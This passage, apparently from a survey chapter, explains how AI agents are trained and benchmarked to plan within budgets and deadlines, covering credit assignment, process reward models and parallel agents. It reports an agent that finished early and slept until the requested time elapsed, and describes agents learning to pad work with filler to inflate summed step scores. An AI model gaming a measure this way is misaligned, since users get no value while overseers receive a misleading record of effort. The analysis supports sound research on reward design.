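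Real shopping is harder because the agent has to find the prices and rules first. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on trips of several days and on shopping lists with coupons. It distinguishes requirements on one choice, such as a three-star hotel, from requirements on the whole plan, such as the budget. Suppose a shopper needs a top that costs 35 and shoes that cost either 60 or 70. A coupon takes 20 off any order of at least 100. The total is 95 with the cheaper shoes, but the more expensive pair brings it to 105, which the coupon cuts to 85.

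The best model in the original test, GPT-5.2, averaged 85.8 out of 100 on its travel plans, but only 35 percent of them were fully correct. One would expect a gap that large when a plan has many requirements. An agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95 percent of the time meets all of them only 36 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed runs of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and found that the most common errors were failures to fit the choices together, such as missing the best combination of items and coupons.

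Models have improved quickly at some planning tasks. On the March 2026 leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5 percent of travel plans completely right, compared with 22.7 percent for Opus 4.5. In shopping, where the agent often has to find the lowest total price, Opus 4.6 scored 56.2 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4 percent.

### Working to a budget or a deadline

A budget limits how much an agent may spend, but it doesn't determine when spending is worthwhile. In a test from *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions using priced tools. A local search cost 18 units and a deep-research tool cost 260. For 115 of the questions, the agent could find the answer only with deep research, which brought the total to about 322 units.

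With a budget of 202 units, GPT-5.4 never used the deep-research tool. With 370 units, which was enough, it used the tool on one question, and with 644 units it used it on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake and overused the tool. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, it bought deep research 1.4 percent of the time on a tight budget and 19.4 percent of the time on a loose one.

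Wu and colleagues score each run on both its answer and its spending. If $C$ is the total cost, $R$ the value of a right answer and $\lambda$ the weight on cost, a run within budget scores $R - \lambda C$ when the answer is right and $-\lambda C$ when it is wrong. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, using deep research lowers the score by 0.26, so it is worth using only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 26 percentage points. An agent that knows only its budget can tell whether it can afford the tool, but not whether the tool is worth using.

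To spend a budget well, the agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the job will need, and agents do this poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs in four environments, including a box-pushing puzzle and software repair. They then returned the model to each point in its own run and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that the task was impossible.

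All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated in every environment. In software repair, the ranges given by Claude Opus 4.7 contained the true figure only 30.3 percent of the time. On runs that eventually failed, the models usually flagged the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping whenever the model declared a task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

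Lin and colleagues found that training improved a small model's predictions of whether a task was feasible more than its estimates of the task's cost. After training on examples, its accuracy at predicting feasibility rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Even after further training with rewards, its predicted ranges for the cost contained the true value at most 47 percent of the time.

Clock time raises a similar problem. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on a task for a full period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock whenever they liked.

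| Agent | Ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Extra work when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | factor of 1.18 | 12.1 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | factor of 1.77 | 5.0 times as long |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | factor of 2.86 | 1.9 times as long |

Claude Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long the user had asked it to work. Someone who wants a quick result might not mind that, since the test measures control over time rather than speed. GPT-6 Astra kept to the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to have finished early and then slept until the time was up. Those runs lasted as long as requested, but the user gained nothing from the extra wait.

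Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents usually overestimate how long a task will take them, while the agents in BAGEN underestimated how much more they would need to spend. The two tests used different models and tasks, and the first mostly measured clock time while the second mostly measured tokens. A user therefore can't correct an agent's estimates by adding or subtracting a standard margin.

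One simple improvement is to show the agent how much time or money it has used so far. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) studied negotiations in which agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in clock time, they often did much better if they were told the time left at each turn than if they were told the limit only at the start. The block robot with a deadline needed the elapsed seconds included in its situation for the same reason.

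### Charging for the whole run

Designers can also build the criterion into training. The agent attempts a task several times, and a program scores each complete run. Training then makes the choices in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. Let $L$ be the length of a run in thousands of tokens and $\lambda$ the charge per thousand. A simple score is

$$R = \text{correct} - \lambda L$$

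where "correct" is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an agent produces four correct runs and the charge is 0.05.

| Length | Score | Difference from the mean of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 thousand tokens | 0.9 | +0.15 |
| 4 thousand tokens | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| 6 thousand tokens | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| 8 thousand tokens | 0.6 | −0.15 |

Every step in a run gets the run's value, so nobody has to judge steps individually. If the block robot tried each method once and the score were minus the time, the mean score would be −15. Each step of the hand method would get +3, and each step of the magnet method would get −3. Driving to the table would get +3 even though it is the slower first step.

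A common version of this training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *STEP*, it also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

For the four runs, the standard deviation is about 0.112, so the values become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the charge were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the differences and the standard deviation would be ten times smaller, and the values would be the same. The size of the charge matters only in groups where some runs fail, so a designer who wanted only a slight preference for short runs would get a strong one whenever all the runs in a group succeeded.

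A penalty on tokens can teach the agent to give up on hard tasks. Suppose success scores 1, the agent solves a task 10 percent of the time, and each attempt takes 8 thousand tokens. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the expected score for a full attempt is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Giving up after 1 thousand tokens scores −0.05, so training favours giving up. A full attempt scores higher on average only if it succeeds more than 35 percent of the time.

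Whether giving up is a mistake depends on how many tokens a right answer is worth to the user. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a right answer is worth 20 thousand tokens. If that matches the user's real preference, the agent should give up. With a penalty below about 0.014, trying is better. But an agent that stops trying also stops improving, and with practice it might have learned to solve the task half the time.

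Designers can avoid this by penalizing token use only in correct runs. The 8-thousand-token attempt then earns an average reward of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, while giving up earns 0. But failed runs then carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to abandon a hopeless one. BAGEN found large savings from abandoning such runs.

Another way is to push for savings only where the agent already does well. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes Toggle, a method that alternates between training with and without a token budget. Toggle enforces the budget only on problems that the model solves often enough, and sets it from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. It shortened output by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance.

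A penalty fixed during training has the same weakness as a label on a step, because it stays the same when the user's trade-off changes. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) instead put the desired length in the prompt and lower the reward according to how far the model's answer is from that length, so the user can choose a length each time. One version penalises answers that are too short as well as too long, which could encourage padding. Another treats the requested length as a maximum.

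### Charging for the right total

The length of an agent's output can be a poor guide to what a run costs. A language model usually rereads the record of the run before each new step, so anything that enters the record early adds to the cost of every later step. In a 40-step run, a 1,000-token tool result that arrives at step 5 adds about 35,000 tokens of later reading, while the same result at step 35 adds about 5,000. Neither the agent nor an onlooker can see this difference from the step alone.

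*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding runs that averaged 40 steps and ended with a record of 48,400 tokens. Because the model reread the record at each step, it processed about a million tokens per run. Much of the record was waste, such as long lists of passed tests and files that turned out to be irrelevant.

The researchers first gave the agent a tool for erasing parts of its own record, but it often continued the task without using the tool, even when they explicitly told it to stop and do so. They then had a separate, cheaper model shorten old steps automatically. In one case, this model cut a step from 1,995 tokens to 259 and kept the information about the one failing test. The agent performed as well as before, and the total cost, including that of the cheaper model, fell by 21.1 to 35.9 percent.

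This saves money without training the agent or changing how it plans. An agent that would take a roundabout route still takes it, but each step costs less. To discourage the route, a designer would have to penalize each run for its actual cost, including the cost of rereading.

### When good steps share the blame

Giving every step its run's value credits steps correctly only on average. Suppose all four earlier runs begin by opening the right file. That step receives +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, which add up to zero. A pointless search that occurs only in the two longest runs receives −0.05 and −0.15, so training discourages it. But if the agent happened to run a useful final check only in the longest run, training would discourage that too. Training may need many more runs to credit the check correctly.

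Chen and colleagues compared 100 failed runs of a computer-using agent with successful ones. They found that 78 of the failed runs included stretches identical to parts of successful runs, and that about 39 percent of the individual steps were valid. Whole-run training penalised the valid steps along with the mistakes.

Their own method, STEP, learns only from successful runs. Every step of a successful run gets the value $(1 - \hat s)R$, where $\hat s$ is the agent's recent success rate on that task, so successes on hard tasks count for more. STEP learned faster than whole-run GRPO on tests of operating computers and phones. However, it does not favor short runs unless $R$ penalizes longer ones. At a success rate of 25 percent, each step gets $0.75R$ whether the successful run took 10 steps or 30, and the longer run supplies three times as many steps to learn from.

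On hard tasks, STEP also samples alternative actions from the model at each step of a successful run. An alternative scores 1 if it matches what the agent did in that run and 0 otherwise. This produces more training data without running the task again, but a quicker action also scores 0 if it wasn't part of the successful run.

GiGPO, the method that HiPER outperformed on household tasks, compares actions taken in the same situation in different runs. Suppose two runs reach the same search page and both end correctly, but the agent needs 2 thousand more tokens after one action and 5 thousand after the other. At a charge of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the remaining costs are 0.1 and 0.25. Their average is 0.175, so the first action gets +0.075 and the second −0.075. This comparison uses the measured remaining cost, which a teacher looking at a single step doesn't have. It also needs several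 runs that pass through the same situation, and these may be rare when an agent writes long documents or programs.

Feedback that covers more of the run isn't always better. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve programs that play Atari games, revising each program after either a single move or a longer stretch of play. Longer stretches worked better in four of the eight games, including Space Invaders, where shots and movements have delayed results. Single moves worked better in the other four, including Freeway, where the model could benefit from revising the program more often.

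### Scoring steps without rewarding length

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a language model's work. Its scores can show which step of a solution went wrong, which a single score for the whole run can't. But adding up the step scores is risky. The solutions below are invented, with each step scored from 0 to 1.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
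| Three sound steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| The same steps and three of filler | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Five steps, one of them wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximises the sum learns to pad its work, and even chooses the solution with a mistake over the short correct one. The same problem arises when people praise every sensible step. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't solve it, because the three solutions then total −0.4, −0.7 and −1.2, while an agent that writes nothing gets 0, the best score.

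*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes judging a solution by its lowest-scoring step. In their experiments, training on the sum of the step scores collapsed almost at once. Training on the minimum matched the results of training on checked final answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. Filler neither raises nor lowers the minimum, so the first two solutions in the table tie, and an agent trained this way still needs a separate penalty for length.

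*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) scores each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. Suppose that chance starts at 0.2 and goes to 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 over four steps. The steps score +0.3, 0, +0.4 and +0.1, with the second scoring 0 because it made no progress. The total is 0.8. Any other route from 0.2 to 1 has the same total, however many steps it takes, because the intermediate values cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

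A designer can extend this to cost by tracking the expected score $R$ instead of the chance of success. A filler step of 1,000 tokens then gets −0.05, because it adds cost without changing the rest of the job. This number is the step's advantage, in units that include both correctness and cost.

The estimated chance of success after a step depends on which model finishes the work. A very capable model can recover from a bad step and a very weak one fails even after a good step, so the estimates differ little between good and bad steps with either model. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model of suitable ability to estimate the chances. They report that reinforcement learning with these step scores needed a sixth to a fifth as many samples as learning from final results.

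Step scores may not be strictly necessary. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from whole-run results needs at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from step rewards. This factor grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps, rather than exponentially. It can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, 50-step runs would need 2,500 times as much data. The paper also shows that advantages make ideal step rewards, which supports scoring each step by the progress it makes rather than asking a model whether it looks good.

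MONA trains an agent on the score for one step at a time, so training doesn't reward the agent for inflating a total across steps. But the agent learns to save tokens over the whole task only if each step's score already includes the cost that the step will add later.

### Repairing a run while it is under way

An agent can also correct a plan without further training. In *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, carries it out, and then looks for the earliest step at which the results contradict the plan. It keeps everything before that step and redoes the rest. For example, if a hotel is full, the agent can keep the train booking and replan from the hotel onwards.

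PIVOT judges a run by adding three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - G) + D + C$$

Here $G$ measures success, $D$ the gap between the plan and what happened, and $C$ the number of tool calls. If $G$ ran from 0 to 1 and the agent added the terms, one extra tool call would cancel out a complete success. In practice, the language model compares the old and new runs and accepts the new run if it judges that run better, so the trade-off between success and the number of tool calls depends on the model's judgement.

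The researchers tested PIVOT on DeepPlanning under two conditions. In one, the agent had to find its own errors. In the other, the benchmark's checker reported which requirements the agent had missed, but not how to meet them. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Travel, average score | Shopping, carts fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 86.0 | 50.8% |
| PIVOT, agent finds its own errors | 89.3 | 55.8% |
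| PIVOT, checker reports the errors | 96.2 | 98.3% |

In shopping, the agent could repair nearly every cart once it knew what was wrong, but it seldom identified the problem by itself. Real users don't have a checker that knows the best possible cart. But on the tasks it solved, PIVOT added only about a quarter as many tokens as a method that criticises a run and then repeats all of it.

Like an agent that asks for help only when it is stuck, PIVOT does not detect when a working method is slow, because no result contradicts the plan. For PIVOT to detect this, the plan would have to include a time limit, or the agent would have to compare the plan with an alternative.

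Waste can also build up from steps that each look reasonable. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that needed an actress's name to answer a question. It found the name in its first search but then searched three more times about the same film. The researchers trained a second agent to watch for this kind of waste and intervene.

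To train the watcher, the researchers returned to saved points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, let the runs finish, and compared the results with runs that had no intervention. AggreVaTe measured an action's value similarly, with an expert completing the task after the action. Over seven sets of questions, the trained watcher raised scores by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task on average, while an untrained watcher raised them by 1.84. The training reward measured whether the agent completed the task, so any savings came from avoiding detours that made completion less likely. Training the watcher to prevent detours that only waste money would require a separate penalty for them.

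### Training agents to work in parallel

Some jobs finish sooner if several agents share them. The Kimi Team trained a lead agent to divide a task among helpers that work at the same time. Counting all their steps would discourage this, because dividing a job rarely reduces the total work. The team instead counts the longest chain of steps, a version of makespan. If the lead agent takes $m_t$ steps in stage $t$ and helper $i$ takes $h_{t,i}$, the length is

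$$\sum_t \left( m_t + \max_i h_{t,i} \right)$$

Suppose the lead agent takes 2 steps to divide a job, three helpers working in parallel take 10, 6 and 4 steps, and the lead agent takes 3 steps to combine their results. The agents take 25 steps altogether, but the longest chain is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15. Splitting the 10-step part between two helpers, with 5 steps each, shortens the longest chain to 2 + 6 + 3 = 11.

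A lead agent that has never divided a task well gets little reward for trying, so it tends to do everything itself. The Kimi Team therefore added a reward for starting helpers. That alone would encourage the agent to start helpers with nothing useful to do, so the team also rewarded subtasks that the helpers completed. Both rewards shrank to zero during training, so that eventually the agent was rewarded only for the result of the whole task. The team kept the helpers unchanged, because otherwise it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad division of the task or from a helper's poor work.

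The trained system finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But the longest chain measures only time. If the lead agent in the example starts a fourth helper that repeats the 10-step part, the longest chain still has 15 steps, while the total rises from 25 to 35. A user who pays for every step would want the score to include both the longest chain and the total, with a weight like the block teacher's $w$ to balance them.
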